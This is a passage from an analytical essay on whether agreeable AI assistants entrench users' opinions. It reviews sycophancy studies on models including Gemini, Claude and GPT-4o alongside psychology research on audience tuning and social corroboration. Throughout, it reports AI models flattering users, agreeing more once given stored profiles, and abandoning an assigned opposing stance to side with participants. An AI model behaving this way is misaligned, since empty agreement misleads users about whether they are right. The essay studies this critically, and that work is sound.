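The tenant's assistant may also change over the month. Many assistants keep earlier messages in context, or store details about the user and draw on them in later conversations. Jain and colleagues tested how this affects their agreement with users, and Penn State, where two of the researchers are based, publicised the results in *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report*.

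For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students at US colleges use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, sending 90 queries each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas. They had adapted these from Reddit posts by people whom other users judged to have behaved badly, and each ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the person had done anything wrong. The models answered with no background, with a student's conversation history, or with a short profile drawn from that history.

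| Model | Sycophantic answers with no background | Change with conversation history (percentage points) | Change with stored profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

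The models may have become more agreeable for reasons other than knowing the user. The prompt that supplied the profile also told the model to personalise its answer, which could account for much of the increase. Sycophantic answers also rose, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama, when Jain and colleagues replaced the students' histories with long artificial conversations about other things. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, shows that the increase isn't inevitable.

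A second test is closer to the tenant's situation. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained policies on subjects such as taxes and immigration, and the students rated how closely the explanations matched their own politics. The conversation history alone made no difference. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, its explanations matched them more closely, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. A tenant who has talked about politics all month might therefore get an explanation of rent caps that is slightly closer to their own views.

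The experiment compared answers with and without two weeks of history. It did not track the change from day to day, although Penn State's headline describes chatbots as becoming more agreeable "over time". It also did not measure whether the students' own opinions moved. It does add to premise 5 a reason why later conversations might have more effect than earlier ones. The assistant may be agreeing more, even if repeating an opinion has less effect each time.

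### Beliefs that escalate over long conversations

In extreme cases, the user and the assistant seem to escalate together. Jain and colleagues mention a ChatGPT user who became convinced, over 300 hours of conversation, that they had discovered a new mathematical formula and were a real-life superhero. Because logs of such conversations preserve the order of events, researchers can see who first raised an idea and whether the assistant's praise came before or after the user's boldest claims.

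Researchers cannot tell from logs whether an assistant strengthened people's beliefs or whether people whose beliefs grew stronger anyway kept writing to it. Suppose a thousand people bring a pet theory to an assistant, and over the following weeks half become more attached to it and half lose interest, whatever the assistant says. Those who lose interest stop writing. The longest logs will come mostly from people whose belief grew, even though the assistant had not influenced anyone. If researchers collect logs from people who came to harm, the sample is even more skewed.

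The assistant's agreement is also difficult to interpret. An assistant that follows its user will sound more enthusiastic as the user does, so their rising enthusiasm doesn't show which of them is leading. Formal models of escalating belief can show that mutual reinforcement would be enough to produce a spiral, but not that it produced a particular one. The user's wording is an imperfect guide to whether their view has changed. The students who spoke about the same issue five times gave shorter justifications as they went on, and a tenant who has already explained their doubts about small landlords may leave them out the next time but still hold them.

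Researchers could avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning some people to discuss the same opinion with an assistant every week and others to discuss a different one each time. A month later, they could compare how certain each group was of the first opinion it had discussed.

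## Fitting one's words to a listener, and whether an AI counts as one

The tenant would probably describe the landlord's letter one way to a neighbour who dislikes the landlord and another way to the sister who lets out a flat. Psychologists call this audience tuning, which means adjusting what one says to the listener's known or presumed attitude. Afterwards, speakers often remember and judge the subject more as they described it, which is called the saying-is-believing effect. The leading explanation is shared reality, the idea that a view feels truer when someone else seems to hold it too. Premise 3 was that a listener who seems to share a view strengthens it, and premise 4 was that people perceive assistants as such listeners. The research on shared reality gives premise 3 some support, but applying it to an assistant is harder than it first appears.

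### The standard experiment

Higgins and Rholes reported the effect in 1978, and most later researchers have followed their procedure. A participant reads a short essay about a man called Donald, whose behaviour could sound good or bad. Someone who rarely changes his mind, for example, might be called persistent or stubborn. The experimenter mentions that the listener knows Donald and either likes or dislikes him. The participant then describes Donald in writing, without naming him, so that the listener can pick him out of a group. After a break, the participant tries to recall the original essay as exactly as possible.

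In an experiment by Higgins and Rholes, people who had read an essay about a man named Donald described him more kindly to a listener who liked him, and they also remembered the essay more favorably. *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, 2005) reports that this memory bias appeared even when Higgins and Rholes waited two weeks before first asking for recall. It did not appear in participants who learned the listener's attitude and expected to write a message but never wrote one. Apparently, knowing the listener's attitude did not bias people's memories unless they also put the slanted version into words.

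Two experiments from the 1950s had suggested that merely expecting an audience was enough to affect what people remembered. In one, Zimmerman and Bauer read students statements about teachers' pay. The students believed they might later address an organisation that either supported or opposed a pay rise. A week later, those expecting to address supporters remembered the favourable statements better than those expecting to address opponents. But Manis, Cornell and Moore (1974) pointed out in *Transmission of Attitude-Relevant Information Through a Communication Chain* that the students were competing to be chosen as speakers, so they had a good reason to concentrate on the arguments the organisation would like.

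If the saying-is-believing effect depends on writing, it is a kind of self-persuasion. If people simply absorb the listener's opinion, it is ordinary social influence, and reading the assistant's opinion would sway the tenant just as much as writing to it.

### When the listener's view sticks

Echterhoff and colleagues ran three experiments at the University of Cologne to find out when tuning affects memory. Students read about "Michael" and described him to "Armin", who supposedly had to identify him among 30 other people. Ten minutes after the students wrote their messages, the experimenter told them whether Armin had succeeded. The feedback came too late to change the messages, so any effect it had on memory had to come from how the students regarded their messages afterwards.

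In the second experiment, there was no feedback and Armin was either a fellow student or a trainee hairdresser, a group the students felt less similar to. The third experiment varied both the feedback and Armin's group. Two coders, who did not know what each student had heard, rated the recalled essays from −5 (extremely negative) to 5 (extremely positive). The table shows how much more positive students' recall was when their listener liked Michael than when their listener disliked him.

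| Experiment | Listener | Feedback | Gap in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (65 people) | Not specified | Identified Michael | 1.47 |
| First | Not specified | Failed to identify him | 0.16 |
| Second (66 people) | Fellow student | None | 1.73 |
| Second | Trainee hairdresser | None | 0.46 (could be chance) |
| Third (127 people) | Fellow student | Identified Michael | 1.94 |
| Third | Fellow student | Failed to identify him | 0.11 |
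| Third | Trainee hairdresser | Identified Michael | 0.85 (p = 0.07) |
| Third | Trainee hairdresser | Failed to identify him | 0.03 |

Students slanted their messages in every condition, including those for the hairdresser. Whether they later remembered Michael that way depended on their view of Armin. On average, they rated the trustworthiness of Armin's judgement of other people at about 4.6 out of 7 if he had identified Michael and 3.5 if he had failed. In the third experiment, the tone of the message predicted the tone of the recall among students with above-average trust (a correlation of 0.44) but not among those with below-average trust (0.01). Trust itself was not randomly assigned, so this result can't show that trust caused the difference, but it fits the idea that speakers believe their own slanted account when they think their listener is a good judge.

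Belonging to the same group seems to matter mainly because it affects trust. In the third experiment, which included feedback, group membership made no reliable difference overall, perhaps because a hairdresser who had just identified Michael had shown good judgement. *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel* (Liang, Lin and Souma, 2021) reports that Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins (2017) also linked the in-group/out-group difference to how much speakers trust the listener as a source of knowledge. This gives premise 4 some support, because an AI, though about as far outside the tenant's social group as a listener can be, could earn the same trust by seeming to understand. Each time an assistant accurately paraphrases a message, it provides something like Armin's successful identification.

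People also tune their messages to get along with a listener, and this may not change what they believe. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that someone who slants a description out of politeness has no reason to take it as true. The messages to the hairdresser seem to be an example, since students slanted them and then remembered Michael more or less as the essay had described him. In a more direct test, Manis and colleagues told each of 96 women that she would or would not like her discussion partner. The women slanted their summaries of a speech towards the partner's opinion, but did so about equally in both cases. The result is weak evidence because the instructions barely affected how much the women liked the partner.

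### Two listeners who disagree

The tenant talks to the assistant shortly before dinner with the sister, and the two listeners have opposite views. Pinelli, Davachi and Higgins (2022), in *Shared Reality Effects of Tuning Messages to Multiple Audiences*, set up a similar situation with 151 students at Columbia University. Each student described a man called James twice, once to a listener who liked him and once to a listener who disliked him. About ten minutes later, the students learned that one listener had identified James and the other had not.

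Students slanted each message to suit its listener. Their recall of the original essay then leaned towards the view of whichever listener had identified James. It scored 0.66 when that listener liked him and −0.01 when that listener didn't. The difference is a little over 0.4 standard deviations, compared with 1.2 among students in the first Cologne experiment whose listener succeeded. Writing for a second audience with the opposite view may partly cancel the effect. Among the 109 students who repeated the recall test a week later, the difference had disappeared.

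The tone of the messages did not explain the result, because everyone had written both a kind description and an unkind one. The groups differed in which listener had understood them. Pinelli and colleagues also quote a 2018 paper by Echterhoff and Schmalbach, which concludes that producing a message "is not necessary for the memory effect" because people can come to share a listener's view in other ways. This is hard to reconcile with the 1978 finding that participants who wrote nothing showed no effect. Perhaps writing is one of several ways of coming to feel that a listener sees things as you do. If so, what psychologists call saying-is-believing comes partly from trusting the listener, and less from the tenant's own words than the name suggests.

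### Typing and talking

People usually type to assistants, whereas the tenant mostly talks to the sister face to face. *The Influence of Communication Modality on the “Saying-Is-Believing” Effect* (2025) compared the two using 70 students at Tianjin Normal University. Each student described one ambiguous person by typing and another face to face. The listener liked both people for half of the students and disliked both for the other half. The table shows how far the students' recall was from neutral, where the maximum distance is 5.

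| Listener's attitude | After typing | After talking face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Liked the person | 1.76 | 3.17 |
| Disliked the person | 2.10 | 0.78 |

Typing therefore went with a larger distortion when the listener was hostile and a smaller one when the listener was friendly. The researchers think people feel freer to be negative when nobody can see them. A simpler possible explanation is that the listener in the room could nod, frown and gesture while the student spoke. Those students also expected to rate and be rated by the listener afterwards. Students' reported sense of shared reality with the listener did not account for the difference between typing and talking.

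If the pattern is real, how it affects the tenant depends on what the tenant and the assistant agree about. Typing would do less to make the tenant remember a helpful neighbour favourably, and more to make them remember the landlord unfavourably.

### From an ambiguous stranger to an opinion about rent

These experiments mostly measure what people remember about a stranger whose behaviour could be read either way. The tenant's support for a rent cap differs because it is an attitude, and because the tenant already holds it.

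Echterhoff and colleagues chose to measure memory rather than how much people liked Michael because people can correct a rating if they suspect something has biased it, and memories are harder to correct. They cite an experiment by Todorov in which explicitly telling people to suit their message to the listener removed the effect on their impressions but not on their memories. Someone who knows they have slanted their account for a listener may therefore discount it when asked what they think, but still remember the facts as they told them.

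The second difference may matter more. Psychologists distinguish between using other people to form a view and using them to check a view one already has. Echterhoff and colleagues say their work concerns only the first, since their participants knew nothing about Michael until they read the essay. They add that people checking an existing view often prefer to compare views with someone unlike themselves. A tenant at 65 on the scale already has a view and is mostly checking it.

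Manis and colleagues tested a political attitude. In their first experiment, 96 women at the University of Michigan, all of whom supported legalising marijuana, heard a neutral speech about it. They then unexpectedly had to summarise the speech for a partner, actually a recording, who had said she was for or against legalisation. The longer the wait between the speech and the summary, up to about 12 minutes, the more the summary leaned towards the partner's view. The women's own opinions shifted towards that view in much the same way.

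Manis and colleagues considered self-persuasion as an explanation for this result, but preferred a simpler one, that the women were influenced directly by hearing their partner's opinion, because the slant of a woman's summary did not consistently predict her final opinion. The experiment also shows that a listener who disagrees can moderate a person's view. Women who had to summarise the speech for an opponent of legalisation ended up less favourable to legalisation than women whose partner supported it.

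The classic effect would apply best to the landlord's letter, which the tenant has read once and could interpret in several ways. Suppose the letter says the landlord "may need to review the arrangement", and the tenant, writing to an assistant that has been sympathetic all month, calls it a threat. A week later the tenant might remember a threatening letter. That memory would then become a reason to support the cap, even though describing the letter did not directly change the tenant's opinion of rent caps.

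### How well the effect replicates

Researchers in the United States, Germany, Japan and China have reported versions of the effect, and Liang and colleagues describe it as replicated many times, but their own results were more mixed. They asked Japanese undergraduates to describe a laptop to a group of six students who had supposedly liked or disliked it, and analysed answers from 51 participants. On average, the group's attitude made no difference to participants' messages, their memories of the laptop's description or their impressions of the laptop. Messages and impressions leaned towards the group's view only among participants who trusted the group and saw it as united. Even these participants' memories did not, although the coders agreed less about the recalled descriptions than about the rest. Effects that depend on a combination of three factors are quite likely to be chance in a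 sample of this size.

Small samples are a problem for much of this research. The large effects at Cologne came from groups of about 16 people. In cognitive dissonance research, a very large effect of free choice, found with ten people per group, disappeared when 39 laboratories tested for it. Several independent teams have, however, found the saying-is-believing effect, and the Tianjin students' memories followed the listener's attitude very strongly. It is still reasonable to expect a large, preregistered experiment to find a smaller effect than the early ones did.

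The experimenters also left out participants who didn't believe in the listener. Pinelli and colleagues excluded 36 people who were suspicious of the study or said that the two listeners weren't real, nearly a fifth of those they tested, and the Tianjin researchers excluded 10 out of 80. This is sensible in a study of communication between people, but unfortunate for premise 4, because someone who doubts that anybody with an opinion of James is at the other end is in much the same position as a sceptical chatbot user. But the listener in most of these experiments was only a name and a sentence or two about what he thought, so people evidently don't need much to treat something as a listener, provided they believe it has a view.

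### When the assistant does the tuning

The experiments work because the participant knows what the listener thinks before composing the message. When the tenant first writes to an assistant about a local rent cap, the assistant usually has no evident view. Instead, the tenant reveals an opinion, and an agreeable assistant then fits its reply to the tenant.

| | Standard experiment | First message to an agreeable assistant |
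|---|---|---|
| Whose attitude is known at the start | The listener's | Nobody's, until the user states one |
| Who adjusts to whom | The speaker to the listener | The assistant to the user |
| What the speaker starts with | Ambiguous information and no opinion | An opinion, and usually some reasons |
| What could change | The speaker's memory and impression | Unclear, since the speaker has not tuned anything |

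Taken literally, then, the classic effect does not apply to the tenant's first message, because the tenant has not slanted the account to suit the assistant and so has no slanted version to start believing. Approval that comes after a person has spoken might still strengthen their view, but that would be a separate effect with its own evidence.

The second message is different because the assistant has taken a position by then. Suppose the tenant, whose support for a cap is at 65, writes that it seems fair on balance but might be hard on small landlords. The assistant replies that the tenant is right to want strong protection against unfair rent rises. In adapting to the tenant's view, it has slightly overshot, expressing something more like a 75 and dropping the doubt about small landlords. Like the students writing to Armin, the tenant now knows the listener's position and may fit the next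 message to it.

This is a hypothesis, and none of the experiments above tested it. A calculation with invented numbers shows what it would predict. In this example, the assistant always restates the tenant's view as 10 points stronger than it is, the tenant's next message falls halfway between their view and the restatement, and their attitude then moves a fifth of the way towards that message. If the tenant starts at 65, the first restatement is 75, the message is 70, and the attitude moves to 66. The second exchange takes the tenant to 67, and after ten exchanges they reach 75.

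The gain depends heavily on how the assistant restates the tenant's view. If it always restated the view as 75, the tenant would move a tenth of the remaining distance in each exchange and be at about 71.5 after ten. If it restated the view accurately, the tenant would stay at 65. If it put the doubt about small landlords back in and restated the 65 as a 60, the tenant would become milder. The same mechanism could therefore produce either entrenchment or moderation, and it depends less on the assistant agreeing with the user than on the assistant exaggerating what the user said.

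One step of the hypothesis has fairly good support. The participants at Lund University often failed to notice that researchers had reversed their answers, and their views then moved towards the reversed answers. If people can overlook a reversal of their opinion, they can probably overlook a restatement that is 10 points too strong. But the Lund participants believed they had marked those answers themselves, whereas the tenant knows the assistant wrote the restatement and may object that it goes too far.

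The effect also depends on trusting the listener's judgement. In Cologne, participants who slanted a message for a listener whose judgement seemed poor showed no matching slant in their memory. A tenant who realises that the assistant is only repeating the tenant's own opinion should not count its agreement as a second opinion. A tenant who takes that agreement for an independent and unbiased judgement would be more open to self-persuasion. Familiarity could strengthen or weaken the effect. After a month, the tenant knows before typing anything that the assistant supports the cap, just as participants in the standard experiment knew their listener's view in advance. But the tenant has also had time to notice that the assistant supports nearly everything, which could reduce trust in its judgement.

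Researchers could test the hypothesis by having an assistant restate each person's view as milder, equally strong or stronger, without adding facts, and then measuring both the person's next message and their final attitude. Telling half the participants that a person wrote the restatement would show how much the effect depends on who they think is listening.

### Who moves towards whom

Two experiments with chatbots tracked both sides of the conversation. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 US adults and gave each one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether parents should use GPS trackers for their children. Some debated the topic for at least ten minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructed to take the opposite side. Others did the same, but the model also had a profile of them, including their age, occupation and written opinion. A control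 group read a single opposing statement and could search the web. The table shows how far each side's position moved on average, in either direction, on a five-point scale.

| Group | People analysed | Change in the person's opinion | Change in the model's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing statement | 83 | 0.75 | None (fixed text) |
| Standard chatbot | 84 | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Chatbot with a profile | 82 | 0.93 | 1.48 |

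Within the margin of error, people who debated a chatbot changed their opinions no more than those who only read a statement. The average distance between a person's position and the standard chatbot's fell from 3.5 points to 1.7, and in most conversations where the two came closer, the chatbot moved further than the person. One participant, arguing that schools should require community service, said they would never have come to love volunteering without such a requirement. The chatbot, which was supposed to argue against the idea, replied that the story showed how a requirement could spark a passion.

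Here the assistant tuned its words to the participants even though it had instructions to disagree. The profile may have increased this tuning, but Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that personalisation also changed people's views more is hard to support, because neither chatbot group differed reliably from the control group. Participants noticed the model shifting towards their views but underestimated how far it had shifted. This matters for the hypothesis about restatements because people are unlikely to discount an adjustment they haven't fully noticed.

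The hypothesis needs the model to overshoot, becoming a more enthusiastic supporter of the participant's view than the participant was. This rarely happened in the experiment, because the model began on the opposite side and on average moved only part of the way to neutral. The figures for participants also do not show whether anyone became entrenched, because they give the size of each change but not its direction.

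Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) did measure direction in *The AI's Poker Face*. They asked 616 people in the UK to rate feminism from 0 (had not gone far enough) to 10 (had gone too far). Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes. The researchers instructed the model to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, to maintain that it had gone too far, or only to keep the conversation going. A control group, rather like the tenant with the notebook, recorded a short statement of their views with no AI involved.

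| What the model had instructions to do | Change in opinion compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Maintain that feminism has not gone far enough | −0.96 |
| Maintain that feminism has gone too far | +0.38 |
| Discuss the subject without an assigned view | −0.37 |

The control group tests whether simply stating a view makes it more extreme. If it did, people on both sides would move away from the middle, and each extra point in someone's first rating would go with clearly more than one extra point in their second. The figure was 1.02, with a standard error of 0.03, so people moved away from the middle little or not at all. However, they may have remembered the number they gave a few minutes earlier, a problem that Downing and colleagues identified in research on repeated opinions.

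The conversations without an assigned view are the closest of the three to ordinary use. In these, opinions moved on average towards feminism, and people who started out thinking that it had gone too far moved most. If the assistant had only repeated each user's opinion back in a slightly stronger form, the two sides would have moved further apart. The model introduced new facts or examples in 73% of these conversations, so ordinary persuasion is the most likely explanation for the shift.

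The assistant was also very agreeable. Frantzi and colleagues used a second AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to classify the transcripts. It labelled the assistant sycophantic in 98% of the conversations without an assigned view and about 87% of the others. The label covers more than outright agreement, because they also counted an assistant as sycophantic if it softened its disagreement so much that it effectively left the user's opinion unchallenged. Sycophancy had no detectable association with opinion change, and it did not push people further in the direction they already leaned. These findings are limited because only about 40 of the 452 conversations were not labelled sycophantic, which leaves few for comparison, and because the study did not randomly assign sycophancy.

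Frantzi and colleagues also used software that converts each turn into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and found that users moved further from where the conversation began than the model did. The apparent conflict with Jiang and colleagues' finding comes from comparing two different kinds of change, since a person can move from discussing equal pay to discussing childcare without changing their opinion of feminism.

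The clearest evidence for premise 4 is how people felt about the conversations. Users whose assistant was sycophantic felt more aligned with it, enjoyed the conversation more and found the assistant more persuasive. Frantzi and colleagues also cite older research suggesting that people apply the same social habits to computers as to one another. So people seem able to hear an assistant as being on their side. But that feeling is only part of shared reality. The Cologne students who slanted their messages for Armin remembered Michael differently only when they also trusted Armin's judgement. Frantzi and colleagues asked users how aligned and how persuasive the assistant seemed, which is close to asking whether they trusted its judgement, but not the same.

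## What a listener's agreement adds

When an assistant replies "you make a strong case", its approval could affect the tenant in three ways. It could reward them for stating their view, so that they state it more often. It could give them evidence that someone else has considered the question and reached the same conclusion. Or it could make them surer of whatever they were thinking as they wrote. Premise 3, that a listener who seems to share a view strengthens it, covers all three. The distinction matters because approval from an assistant that approves of nearly everyone can still be a reward, but it is much weaker evidence.

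### Approval as a reward

In the 1950s, some psychologists treated conversation as a behaviour that rewards could shape, much as food shapes how often a rat presses a bar. In *The Control Of The Content Of Conversation*, Verplanck (1955) had 17 students each talk for at least half an hour with one or two people, mostly friends and roommates, who didn't know they were in an experiment. Topics included holidays, Marxism and Liberace. The students counted only statements that began with a phrase such as "I think" or "I believe" as opinions, and tallied them with marks that looked like doodles.

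With 17 of the 24 speakers, the students only counted statements for the first ten minutes. For the next ten, they either agreed with every opinion or paraphrased it, and for the last ten they disagreed or said nothing. The other seven speakers heard agreement, then silence, then agreement again. The table shows the median share of statements that were opinions.

| Speakers | First ten minutes | Second ten minutes | Third ten minutes |
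|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 32% (counting only) | 56% (agreement or paraphrase) | 33% (disagreement or silence) |
| 7 | 57% (agreement) | 30% (silence) | 60% (agreement) |

All 24 speakers offered a larger share of opinions when the student approved or paraphrased, although they didn't talk reliably more overall. Paraphrasing worked about as well as agreeing, but less consistently. Someone who paraphrases a view hasn't endorsed it, so attention may have been enough of a reward. (Listeners who accept what people say without agreeing can even make their views milder.)

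These results are suspiciously tidy. The students both held the conversations and did the counting, and they knew what Verplanck hoped to find. Verplanck considered the possibility that they had made up the data and "rejected [it] without hesitation", citing their earlier work and the consistency of the figures. But when Azrin and colleagues tried to repeat the experiment in 1961, also with student experimenters, they found that students had departed from the procedure and invented data. This makes the figures from Verplanck's students hard to rely on, though it doesn't prove that they did the same.

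There is other evidence that people find agreement rewarding. *Performance changes in human conditioning as a function of shifts in the magnitude of attitudinal reinforcement* cites several studies that used agreement with people's attitudes as the reward in a conditioning task. In those studies, features of the agreement affected how fast people responded.

Even if Verplanck's figures are right, they show only that people voiced opinions more often, not that they held them more strongly. If approval encourages a tenant to write to the assistant eight times a month instead of four, the tenant has more chances to persuade themselves. That would support premises 1 and 5, but premise 3 requires that approval change the attitude itself.

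Two experiments from the same period did measure attitudes. Scott (1957) had students debate in front of their classes, each arguing for the side they opposed, and used a rigged vote to tell some of them that they had won. Those students moved further towards the side they had argued for than the students who were told they had lost. Insko (1965) had interviewers telephone students at the University of Hawaii to ask about a proposed spring festival. The interviewers said "good" after favourable answers from some students and after unfavourable answers from others. The effect of this approval was still detectable a week later, when the students filled in a paper questionnaire in a different setting.

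The effect of hearing "good" lasted a week, which is a long time, and the change of setting makes it less likely that the students were just trying to please the interviewer. But neither experiment shows that the reward itself caused the change in attitude. A debater who hears that the class voted for them also learns that other people found their arguments convincing, and a student who hears "good" after every favourable answer learns what the interviewer thinks of the festival.

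Ostrom and Goldstein, in *Reinforcement and prior information in the judgment of others’ attitudes* (1970), tested the second of these possibilities. An actor posing as another student interviewed about 90 women at Ohio State University on pay television. He sat behind a partition and said "good" either to all of a woman's favourable answers or to all her unfavourable ones. Beforehand, some of the women had seen a form on which he supposedly rated himself extremely favourable to pay television, some had seen one with an extremely unfavourable rating, and the rest had no information about his opinion. In all three groups, the women thought him more favourable if he had said "good" to favourable answers. So people treat "good" as evidence of a listener's opinion, even when they have already read that opinion.

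This fits an explanation by Insko and Cialdini, which Ostrom and Goldstein set out to test. Insko and Cialdini proposed that people infer from approval where a likeable interviewer stands, and that their attitudes move if that position differs from their own. If they are right, the tenant's support for the cap should stay at 65 when the assistant seems to share that level of support, and should rise only if the tenant thinks the assistant favors the cap more strongly than they do.

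The attitude experiments also differ from ordinary use of an assistant in what the listener approved of. Insko's interviewers approved of answers on one side only, so a student with mixed feelings heard "good" in response to only half of them. Verplanck's students agreed with every opinion. An assistant that praises both the tenant's case for the cap and their worry about small landlords is more like Verplanck's students, and its approval gives the tenant no reason to favour one thought over the other. An assistant that praises the case and ignores the worry is more like Insko's interviewers.

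### Agreement as evidence

*Social Corroboration and Opinion Extremity* (Baron et al., 1996) studied more directly how people respond to learning that others share their position, which it calls social corroboration. In the first study, college women rated how attractive people were, and their ratings became more extreme when others agreed with them and less extreme when others disagreed. In the second, dental patients gave more extreme ratings of a dental chair's comfort after either fellow patients or the dentist had agreed with them. In the third, corroboration made people more confident and led them to donate more to charity, so the effect extended to behavior as well as ratings.

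This is the best support for premise 3 so far, because it covers both extremity and certainty and comes from several kinds of people and judgements. It also suggests that agreement can strengthen a view without self-persuasion, since people can judge a chair comfortable without constructing an argument.

Baron and colleagues concluded that corroboration makes people more confident and that confidence then makes them more extreme. Their fourth study only partly supports this. Corroboration affected confidence more when people had seen what they were rating only briefly, which makes sense because people who have had less time to judge have more to learn from others. But its effect on extremity was no larger after a brief look, although it should have been if confidence drives extremity.

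Other people's agreement is informative because they might have disagreed. A patient who hears that the dentist also finds the chair comfortable has presumably no reason to think that the dentist would have said the same about any chair. To see how much this matters, suppose the tenant has quarrelled with the landlord and is 60% sure of having behaved properly. A friend hears the story and takes the tenant's side. How much surer the tenant should become depends on how often the friend would side with a tenant who was in the right, compared with one who was in the wrong:

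new odds = old odds × (chance of approval if right ÷ chance of approval if wrong)

Suppose a tenant thinks there is a 60% chance they are right, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and a friend approves of their view. If the friend would approve 70% of the time when the tenant was right and 30% of the time when the tenant was wrong, the odds become 1.5 × 70/30, or 3.5 to 1, which is a 78% chance. If the friend would approve either way, the ratio is 1 instead of 70/30, and the tenant should stay at 60%.

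For assistants, the chance of approval if wrong is roughly the share of sycophantic answers Jain and colleagues found in their test with personal dilemmas. They didn't use these dilemmas to measure how often assistants approve of people who behaved well, so the table's 95% for that case is an assumption.

| Who approves | Approval if the tenant was wrong | How sure the tenant should be afterwards (from 60%) |
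|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no background | 30% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a stored profile of the user | 75% | 66% |
| GPT 4.1 Mini, no background | 73% | 66% |
| GPT 4.1 Mini, with a stored profile of the user | 89% | 62% |

These models were from 2025, and newer ones may differ. But the same words of approval from the same model were much weaker evidence that the user was right once the model had a profile of the user. The tenant may well trust the approval more, because an assistant that remembers the whole history with the landlord seems better placed to judge.

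Repeated approval makes the mistake worse. A tenant who treated three approving replies as coming from three independent friends, each as discerning as the one above, would go from 60% to 95%. Even a perfectly honest assistant adds little by approving the same story again, because whatever led it to approve the first time will probably do so again. People don't always allow for this. Weaver and colleagues (2007) found that how often people hear an opinion in a group affects their estimate of how widely the group shares it. They attribute this to the opinion coming to mind more easily, rather than to conscious reasoning about why someone would repeat it. In the group experiments by Brauer and colleagues, however, hearing the same person's view again did not reliably affect how extreme people's own views were.

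### Whether users know how cheaply the approval comes

A user who knew that the assistant would also have backed the other side could discount its approval, but it isn't clear how many users do. In a study by Jiang and colleagues, people who debated a chatbot underestimated how far it had moved towards them. Users in a study by Frantzi and colleagues found sycophantic assistants more persuasive, which would be surprising if they had discounted the agreement. Neither team asked participants what the assistant would have told someone with the opposite opinion.

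This is also hard to learn from ordinary use. The tenant tells the assistant only one side of the quarrel, and it approves each time. An excellent judge would also approve if the tenant were right, and so would an assistant that approves of everyone. They would reply differently to the landlord, but the tenant doesn't see those replies. The sister might, if she asks her own assistant about rent caps and the two compare answers. The tenant could also start a new conversation without stored memories and describe the quarrel as the landlord would. If the assistant sides just as warmly with the landlord, its earlier approval was no evidence that the tenant was right.

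People might think an agreeable assistant's approval should count for little and still feel better when they get it. If that feeling makes them more certain of their views, knowing that the assistant is agreeable would only partly protect them.

### Confidence in thoughts one already has

Petty, Briñol and Tormala (2002) proposed the self-validation hypothesis, that people's thoughts affect their attitudes more when they are confident that those thoughts are valid. If two people read the same proposal and both think "this would save money", the one who is more confident in that thought will be persuaded more by it. The confidence can come from something unrelated to the thought. In one procedure, people list their thoughts and then recall times when they felt confident or full of doubt, and the feeling carries over to the thoughts they have just listed.

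Confidence can therefore make someone with favourable thoughts more favourable and someone with unfavourable thoughts less so. *Self-Validation Theory* (Briñol, Petty and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which athletes recorded either positive or negative statements about themselves and listened to them while nodding or shaking their heads. They then did a vertical jump, a squat test and a deadlift. Athletes who nodded performed better than those who shook their heads when the statements were positive, and worse when they were negative.

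An assistant replies at a good moment for this, just after the user has put their thoughts into words. Suppose two tenants support the cap at 65 and each explains why to an assistant. The first finds four good reasons and has one doubt. The second starts confidently but can't say how a cap would help anyone who doesn't already have a flat, and ends up with one reason and four doubts, most of which they leave out of the message. The assistant tells both of them, "you make a strong case".

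The hypothesis has no formula, but an invented one illustrates what it implies. Each reason adds up to 2 points to a tenant's support and each doubt subtracts up to 2, in proportion to the tenant's confidence in that thought. Without a reply, both tenants are 50% confident in all their thoughts. Approval raises that to 80%, either for every thought or only for the reasons.

| | No reply | Approval raises confidence in every thought | Approval raises confidence only in the reasons |
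|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant with four reasons and one doubt | 68.0 | 69.8 | 70.4 |
| Tenant with one reason and four doubts | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 |

The middle column shows what the self-validation hypothesis predicts if approval works like a memory of feeling confident. The assistant's praise makes the second tenant less favourable to the cap. If that happens often, premise 3 holds only for people whose explanations go well, and an agreeable assistant does the least harm to the people with the worst reasons.

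That prediction seems doubtful for this particular reply, because a memory of feeling confident has nothing to do with rent, whereas "you make a strong case" is a judgement of the tenant's reasons and contradicts the second tenant's private doubts. A tenant who believes it may conclude that the explanation went better than it felt, which is closer to the last column. Praise for the person, such as "you've clearly thought about this carefully", may instead make the second tenant more sure of everything they have been thinking, including that the cap might not work. If they write their doubts down and the assistant calls them reasonable, that strengthens those doubts most.

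The evidence has other limits. Much of what Briñol and colleagues review concerns performance in tests, sport and economic games rather than opinions about policy, and Briñol and Petty developed the theory themselves. They also say that self-validation takes effort, because people have to both have thoughts and judge whether those thoughts are any good. Someone who types one line about rent caps and skims the answer probably doesn't make that effort.

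### When approval becomes expected

After a month, the tenant can roughly predict the assistant's replies. The effect of approval as evidence should fade most, because the tenant learns nothing about the cap from approval they could have predicted no matter what they wrote. The findings by Baron and colleagues therefore shouldn't fully apply when people know the listener approves of nearly everyone. They could still apply to new users and to anyone who thinks the assistant agrees with them because they are right.

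The boost to confidence will probably fade more slowly. In self-validation experiments, people become surer of a thought because of an unrelated feeling, so approval might raise confidence even if it is no evidence for the thought. But Briñol and colleagues explain this as people mistaking the source of the feeling. A tenant who can tell that the pleasant feeling came from flattery is less likely to make that mistake. Experiments with chatbots that approve without adding facts could test how much of the effect remains.

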